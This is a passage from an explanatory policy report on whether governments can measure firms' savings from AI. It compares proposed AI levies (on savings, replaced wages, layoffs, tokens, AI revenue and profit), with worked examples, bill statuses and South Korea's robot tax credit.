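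The remaining three-quarters was real by the same estimate, and Chen and colleagues calculate that doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity by 9 percent. British evidence also suggests that such incentives increase real research. In 2008 Britain raised the size limit for its more generous research tax relief. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared firms just below the new limit with firms just above it. The eligible firms reported more research and also obtained more patents, which they could not have done just by relabelling expenses such as office rent as research. The effect lasted up to seven years.

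### What a baseline needs

Neither scheme tests a baseline for AI savings, so what follows is inferred from how the schemes work. Four conditions seem to matter most, and a firm's AI savings meet them only partly.

Medicare can average over many similar cases. If patients' yearly costs have a standard deviation of $20,000, the average for 10,000 patients has a standard error of $200, or less than 2 percent of that average. Millions of patients elsewhere provide a growth rate that no single ACO controls. A large support centre has enough queries to average this way, and other firms' centres could supply the trend. But a firm has only one legal department, and its merger work this year may differ greatly from last year's. Once most support centres use AI, their trend will also no longer represent work without it.

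The second condition is that the recipient doesn't control the data. Medicare knows what it spent because it paid the bills, and much of the gaming happens where it has to rely on the ACO for data, such as diagnoses. For AI, payroll tax records and suppliers' invoices could confirm most of what a firm spends now. But the estimate of how many people it would have needed without AI comes from its own query logs and staffing rules, which are much easier to shape. Firms could also relabel improvements as AI, or as something else, even more easily than they can relabel spending as research. IBM could describe the same project as AI, automation or better cost control, depending on whether the label brought a subsidy or a tax.

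The unit of output also has to stay comparable. A year of care for one patient is reasonably stable after adjusting for illness. A resolved query is nearly as stable if someone checks whether customers have to ask again. A pull request is not a stable unit because AI changes its size, and a policy briefing is even harder to count.

Finally, the payer needs a right to audit and correct the result. After billing for two types of urinary catheter surged suspiciously in 2023, CMS's *Mitigating the Impact of Significant, Anomalous, and Highly Suspect Billing Activity* (2024) excluded those claims from the agency's calculations. Otherwise, ACOs would have looked wasteful that year, and some would have received inflated benchmarks later. A government could give tax inspectors similar powers over AI savings, for example to exclude queries caused by a product recall from a support team's count.

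A baseline might therefore be reliable enough to base incentive payments on at a high-volume support centre, but not for IBM's company-wide figure of $4.5 billion. The support centre would still need a rule for resetting its baseline. If the invented team from the first section resets its baseline after five years, its measured saving falls from $240,000 a year to zero, even though it still spends less than it would without AI. If the baseline never changes, an inspector in 2040 would compare the team with a way of working that nobody there remembers.

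## What proposed AI levies would measure

A government can avoid the problem with baselines by taxing something other than the saving, as most of the AI levies proposed by American lawmakers do. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges on things as different as data centres' water use and inherited wealth. The charges most relevant to replacing staff use six levy bases, the quantities from which a tax authority calculates the bill.

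| Levy base | What the authority must measure | Who has the records | An easy way to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings credited to AI | What the firm would have spent without AI | The firm | Declare no saving |
| Wages of replaced workers | How many jobs AI replaced, and their pay | The firm; payroll tax records show past pay | Leave vacancies unfilled |
| Layoffs | Dismissals, and their cause if only AI layoffs count | The firm and unemployment agencies | Use contractors |
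| Tokens or computing power | Usage and its price | AI suppliers and data centres | Run a model in-house or abroad |
| AI companies' revenue or equity | Sales of AI, or shares issued | AI companies | Bundle AI with other products |
| Profit and capital income | Taxable income | Tax authorities | Shift profits to low-tax countries |

### Taxing the saving itself

Suppose a government charged firms 20 percent of whatever they saved with AI. The hypothetical support team from the first section announced a saving of $1.5 million, but its recurring saving was $240,000. The last column of the table shows a 20 percent subsidy instead of the levy.

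| Saving the firm declares | Levy | Yearly gain after the levy | Yearly gain with a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million, as announced | $300,000 | −$60,000 | $540,000 |
| $240,000, the recurring saving | $48,000 | $192,000 | $288,000 |
| None | $0 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

Under the levy, the firm does best by declaring no savings, and it could defend that figure without inventing any records. It could assign another $240,000 of general IT costs to the AI project, or decide that without AI it would have needed 85 people to handle the queries, not 90. The firm would probably also stop telling investors that it saved $1.5 million, or credit the smaller payroll to "process improvement", because a tax inspector could cite the figure as evidence. Researchers would then lose even the unreliable numbers they have now.

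A subsidy would reverse the bias. The firm would want to count all thirty jobs and leave out the supervisors' time, and the government would pay it $300,000 for a saving of $240,000. Some real projects would go ahead only because of the subsidy, but the government couldn't tell how many from the declared figures.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 515, which paired a tax with a tax break, came closest to this kind of levy. It defined a "productivity gap" as the rise in revenue per employee hour when a firm materially reduces its Connecticut payroll while its revenue holds steady or grows, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Raised Bill No. 515* (2026). The surcharge would reflect the difference between the firm's historical productivity and its reduced payroll, and the state would collect it "on an ongoing basis", according to *‘Productivity Tax’ Resurfaces in Budget Bill* by CBIA, the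 state's main business lobby, which opposed the bill.

This definition of the gap does not refer to AI. A firm that moved thirty jobs from Hartford to Boston or gave the work to a contractor would also show a gap. If the invented firm's revenue held steady while its payroll fell by $1.36 million, the definition would leave out the $0.8 million it spends on AI fees and supervision. The state could check the gap from payroll and tax records, so the surcharge would be fairly easy to administer, but it would not be a tax on AI savings.

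The tax break did depend on technology, since it would have exempted revenue above a firm's three-year average if the increase came from "collaborative technology" and the workforce stayed stable. A firm with $10 million in revenue that has grown 3 percent a year through inflation alone is about $570,000 above its three-year average. If its workforce stayed stable, it would only need to attribute that increase to the software to get the exemption.

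The bill did not set a rate but told a state agency to draw up a plan by January 2027. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that a consultant for this work would cost up to $300,000. McCallum (2026) reported in *CT ponders penalty for businesses replacing workers with AI* that a committee approved the bill 34 to 20, with Republicans opposed. The bill then died in the Senate, according to CBIA's *Bill Tracker*, though its plan also appeared in a budget bill.

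Governments can subsidise AI without measuring savings. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a credit for 30 percent of what a company spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). An inspector would need only the receipts, although companies might relabel ordinary training as AI training, as Chinese firms relabelled administrative costs as research.

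### The wages of people AI replaced

Xavier Oberson, a tax lawyer at the University of Geneva, proposed in the late 2010s that firms pay tax on an imputed salary for each robot, roughly what they would have paid the people it replaced. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports that he took the idea from Switzerland's tax on homeowners, who owe tax on the rent their own house would fetch. That rent can be checked against what tenants pay for similar houses nearby, and the imputed salary can be checked against what other firms pay, as long as they still employ people in that job.

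The number of salaries is harder to determine. At the invented firm, AI replaced 20 people who would now earn $52,000 each, so the imputed salaries total $1.04 million. A 20 percent tax would be $208,000, leaving the firm $32,000 of its $240,000 saving. If the inspector counted all 30 lost jobs, the firm would owe $312,000, more than it saved, and would be better off switching the AI off. Even with the right count, the tax doesn't depend on what the AI costs to run, so it takes a far larger share of the gain from a project with a thin margin than from a very profitable one.

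New York's proposed robot tax act uses a much smaller base. A company that replaced a worker with technology would owe the equivalent of the state and local taxes and fees on that worker's pay in the final year of employment, according to BillTrack50's *Robot tax act* (2025). If those taxes and fees came to 5 percent of pay, the charge for 20 jobs would be $52,000. This roughly matches what the state loses, at least until the workers find other jobs.

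Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, think the number of replaced workers would sometimes be easy to establish, for example when a call centre swaps its agents for chatbots. The case of Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs suggests that the number can be hard to establish even in call centres. The paper's harder cases are a law firm that hires fewer junior lawyers and a new company that uses machines from its first day. The new company has replaced nobody, so it would pay no levy while undercutting an older rival that has to pay one. Congress could instead list the work that people ought to do and tax any firm that uses machines for it, but Wamhoff and colleagues doubt that lawmakers could agree on the list or that it would stay right for long.

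### Layoffs, for any reason or only because of AI

The New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025) would impose a surcharge of 2 percent of business income on corporations that dismissed enough people, or substantially cut their hours, because of AI or similar technology. The threshold is 25 people for employers with 100 to 250 staff and 250 people for those with more than 1,000.

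If the support team is the whole company, the company dismissed 30 people but AI replaced only 20, so whether it owes anything depends on the baseline. The amount owed is not tied to the saving. A company with $10 million of business income would pay nothing after its twenty-fourth AI layoff and $200,000 after its twenty-fifth. A company that made a loss would pay nothing, however many people it replaced.

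State Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the act, left the tax out of the reporting bill that the legislature passed in June 2026. She told National Law Review that people kept asking where the money would go and "we didn't have a clean enough answer" (*New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026), so she dropped the tax over how to use the revenue, before measurement became the obstacle.

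The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* proposes a fine that depends on what executives say. A company with rising profits that announced more than 1,000 layoffs on an earnings call and attributed them to AI would pay a fine equal to a year of the laid-off workers' wages. The fine is meant to stop investors from rewarding such announcements, and it might. But a company dismissing 2,000 people who earn $80,000 each could avoid a $160 million fine by not mentioning AI on the call.

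A charge on all layoffs can be levied without establishing what caused them, and American states already have one. Under experience rating, an employer's unemployment insurance tax rises when its former staff claim benefits. Agencies need to know who claimed and for how long, which they already do, but not whether a chatbot or a lost client was responsible. If the purpose is to pay for the cost of unemployment, the cause doesn't matter, because the cost is the same either way.

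In practice the charge is weak. Suppose the invented firm's 30 former employees each claim $6,000 in benefits, or $180,000 in total. Some states tax only the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $490,000 for the remaining 70 staff. At an assumed top rate of 6 percent, the firm would pay at most $29,400 a year, so it would need more than six years to cover the benefits even if it owed nothing for anyone else. States could raise the ceilings, but the tax would then hurt employers most in a recession. Employers could also avoid it by leaving vacancies unfilled, since people who resign usually can't claim.

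### Tokens, computing power and electricity

AI suppliers already count tokens to bill their customers, so a tax on usage would need few new records. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge companies behind large AI models the higher of two amounts, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*:

Tax = the larger of 2% × market value of tokens processed and 3% × revenue from AI services

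Revenue here includes certain dealings with related companies. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, as they might be for a company that gives away a popular chatbot. A supplier that sells everything at market price would pay the 3 percent.

A levy on the market value of tokens also does not depend on how companies count them. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt produces different counts in different models. Suppose one model answers a query in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a rival answers it in 800 tokens at $12.50 per million. Both answers cost one cent. A fixed charge per token, which the California politician Tom Steyer suggested, would tax the first supplier 25 percent more, and suppliers could cut their tax by redefining the token. For this reason, *Tax AI to Create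 Jobs* (Casar, 2026), written before the bill, proposed measuring computing power as well as tokens.

If $500,000 of the invented firm's AI costs are fees and the supplier passes on the whole 3 percent, the tax costs the firm $15,000 a year. The firm would owe the same tax if the project were losing money. If the price of AI fell by 90 percent, the firm's fees would drop to $50,000 and its saving would rise from $240,000 to $690,000, but the tax would fall to $1,500. Usage may well grow when the price falls, which would offset some of this, but a tax on the value of tokens can move in the opposite direction from the saving.

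The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 percent, counting people who have given up looking for work. The tax would then respond to harm without requiring any firm to report what it saved. But an ordinary recession would also raise the rates, so there would still be a question of how much of the country's unemployment AI caused.

A company using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the levy if it did so "to reduce workforce costs", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). To apply this test, an inspector would have to know what the payroll would otherwise have been, or at least what the firm intended. A firm could say that the model helps its existing staff give better answers, and then not replace those who leave.

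Other proposals would tax AI further up the supply chain. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Utilities meter the electricity they supply, but Wamhoff and colleagues warn that power generated on site may never pass through a utility's meter. Meter readings also don't show whether the electricity ran a chatbot or a film-streaming service, or whether either one replaced a worker.

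### What AI companies earn and own

In February 2026, Senator Brian Schatz planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The rate would rise with revenue, and companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable profit. Ramzanali explains that taxing revenue is appealing because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But a company that spends $110 to deliver a $100 service would still owe tax on the $100.

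A company's accounts show its revenue but may not show how much of it comes from AI. If a $30 office subscription includes an AI assistant, the seller can decide how much of the $30 to attribute to AI. It could assign $2 to the assistant and $28 to the word processor.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising, AI usage and "excess profits" at AI firms to pay for an AI Horizon Fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Taxing excess profits also requires a baseline, which is the profit a company would normally make. Governments have more practice estimating this baseline, since they can apply a standard rate of return to the money a company has invested.

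U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would collect shares instead of cash. A company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would issue new shares until the government owned half of it, so a company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000. The government wouldn't need to estimate profits, savings or the company's value to collect the tax, but it would later have to value the shares to work out the fund's yearly spending, which is 5 percent of the total.

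It is hard to decide who should owe the tax. Osmonbekov describes the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it also covers companies that make chips for AI, run AI data centres or build advanced robots. A carmaker with a robotics division could therefore owe the tax, while a bank that replaced 5,000 people with another company's AI would bear some of the cost only if its supplier raised prices.

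### Ordinary profit

The corporate income tax already takes part of any saving that becomes taxable profit. If the invented firm's whole $240,000 does, the American federal rate of 21 percent collects $50,400, slightly more than the 20 percent levy would. The tax applies whether the profit came from AI, better management or higher prices, so nobody has to determine the source. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, the tax collects less because the firm hasn't kept the gain.

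This works only if companies pay the tax. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Wamhoff and colleagues propose limiting profit-shifting to tax havens, taxing investors' capital gains more like wages, and ending full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of a machine in the year of purchase.

In one example, a company borrows $500,000 for a machine and repays it over ten years, while another pays an employee $50,000 a year for ten years. Each deducts a total of $500,000, which saves it $105,000 in tax. The first company gets the whole saving at once, while the second gets it over ten years. At 5 percent interest, the second company's savings are worth about $85,000 today, so the machine has a tax advantage of about $20,000.

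The Tax Foundation, a research group that wants taxes to be neutral between types of investment, denies that the tax code favours automation. It notes that firms can always deduct pay in full, which isn't always true of investment. The example does depend on the loan, since a company that pays cash for its machine deducts the cost when it spends the money, as it would with wages. A firm that rents AI by subscription deducts the fee each year like a salary, so ending full expensing would not affect it directly. Payroll tax would still favour the subscription, because an employer pays $3,825 (7.65 percent) on a $50,000 salary and nothing on the AI fee.

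### Where the bills stand

No AI levy in this table has become law.

| Proposal | Charge | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 515 | Surcharge on a productivity gap, no rate set | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |
| New York workforce stabilization act | 2% of business income | Returned to committee after amendment; sponsor dropped the tax from a later bill |
| New York robot tax act | Taxes and fees on a replaced worker's final year of pay | In committee since January 2026 |
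| Casar, H.R. 10044 | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | In House committees since August 2026 |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Kelly | Advertising, AI usage and excess profits | Introduced in September 2026 without co-sponsors |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue, no rate given | Planned in February 2026 |
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Half of the company's shares | In the Senate Finance Committee since June 2026 |
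| Warner, S. 5054 | Limits on full expensing for data centres | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Wyden | Data centres' receipts, and an end to their tax breaks | White paper in August 2026 |

The federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### The economic case for taxing automation

A firm that pays a special AI levy on top of corporate tax pays more tax on savings from AI than on any other savings. Economists have offered several reasons that might justify this, and few require measuring what a firm saved.

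*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that American taxes took more than 25 percent of the return to labour, but only about 5 percent of the return to equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose a job costs $100 with a person and $110 with a machine before tax, and taxes add 25 percent to the first and 5 percent to the second. The firm pays $125 for the person or $115.50 for the machine, so it automates even though the machine uses more resources. In the paper's model, moving to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4 percent. A government could do that by changing two general tax rates. It would want a separate tax on automation only if it couldn't change those rates enough, and would aim that tax at tasks that people still do nearly as cheaply as machines.

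Other economists ask whether a tax on robots could help workers who lose out, even if the tax code had no bias. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modelled workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to retrain. Taxing robots keeps up demand for these workers and therefore their pay. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations and the tax would only make production more expensive. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimated the best tax at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, based on evidence of how robots change wages at each level of the pay scale. Both approaches rely on good estimates for the whole economy rather than the savings of a single firm such as IBM. Surveys and payroll records from many firms could supply those estimates for AI.

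Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms lay off more people than is good even for their owners, because workers are also customers. Suppose replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 but costs its industry $15,000 in profit because that worker buys less. If ten equal firms share the loss, the firm replacing the worker bears only $1,500 of it and goes ahead. When all ten do the same, they all end up poorer. A tax of $13,500 per replaced worker, equal to the loss that falls on the other nine firms, would stop them. A tax on profit wouldn't, because it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

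The argument holds only if displaced workers remain without comparable pay and owners don't replace the workers' lost spending by spending the gains themselves. The payroll studies have found so little that it isn't clear either condition holds for AI so far. This tax would also require counting the work each firm has automated. That is easier than measuring a saving because the count doesn't include AI fees and supervision, but the tax authority would still have to decide whether AI replaced 20 or 30 people at the support desk.

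Lawmakers need to measure each firm's saving if they argue on grounds of fairness that a company that gained by replacing people should hand back part of the gain. That was roughly the idea in Connecticut. Lawmakers who mainly want to replace lost revenue don't need this measurement. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, and the Treasury will see any fall in its own receipts, whatever caused it.

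Critics reply that such taxes fall on useful investment. Christopher Davis of CBIA told Connecticut lawmakers that their surcharge "effectively punishes employers for becoming more efficient", including through better processes or new equipment. Leddy reports that Gordon and Patel, who wrote *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, think a specific AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough money to fix the public finances, and that they would rather change how the country taxes capital in general. Casar accepts that his tax might slow adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt.

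Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. If a parts supplier and a carmaker both pay tax on the AI they use, the tax enters the price of the car twice, and both firms have a reason to avoid AI even where it is cheaper. A tax on the finished car or on a personal chatbot subscription doesn't distort production in this way. By this standard, Casar's tax shouldn't apply when the customer is a business, but that is where it would discourage the replacement of staff.

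The disagreement is largely about whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Choi and Connell extended a standard model of automation and found any fixed policy "unacceptably fragile", according to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026). A tax that protects jobs if AI replaces workers would hold down wages if AI makes them more productive. Casar's sliding rate is one way to hedge, although it still starts at 2 or 3 percent when unemployment is low.

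### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea made automation slightly more expensive by reducing a subsidy rather than adding a tax, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. Companies there could subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bill. In 2017 the government decided to cut this credit from 3 to 1 percent for large companies and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones, starting in 2018. Small companies kept their 7 percent credit.

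To apply the tax credit, officials needed only an invoice and a list of qualifying equipment. After the credit was cut, a robot priced at 100 million won cost a large company 99 million instead of 97 million, regardless of how many workers it replaced, if any. This increase of about 2 percent happens to be within Costinot and Werning's range for the best robot tax.

Automation continued after the cut. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 710 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea in 2017 and 1,012 in 2023, the highest density in the world. But South Korea might have had even more robots without the cut, and other policies changed during the same period. The government raised the minimum wage by 16.4 percent in 2018, which gave firms a new reason to automate, and temporarily increased the credits again in 2020.

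Small companies, whose credit stayed the same in 2018, could serve as a comparison group, but a shaky one. They employ more people at the minimum wage, so that year's wage increase gave them more reason than large companies to buy robots. If large companies' robot purchases then grew more slowly than small companies', either the smaller credit or the higher wage could explain it.
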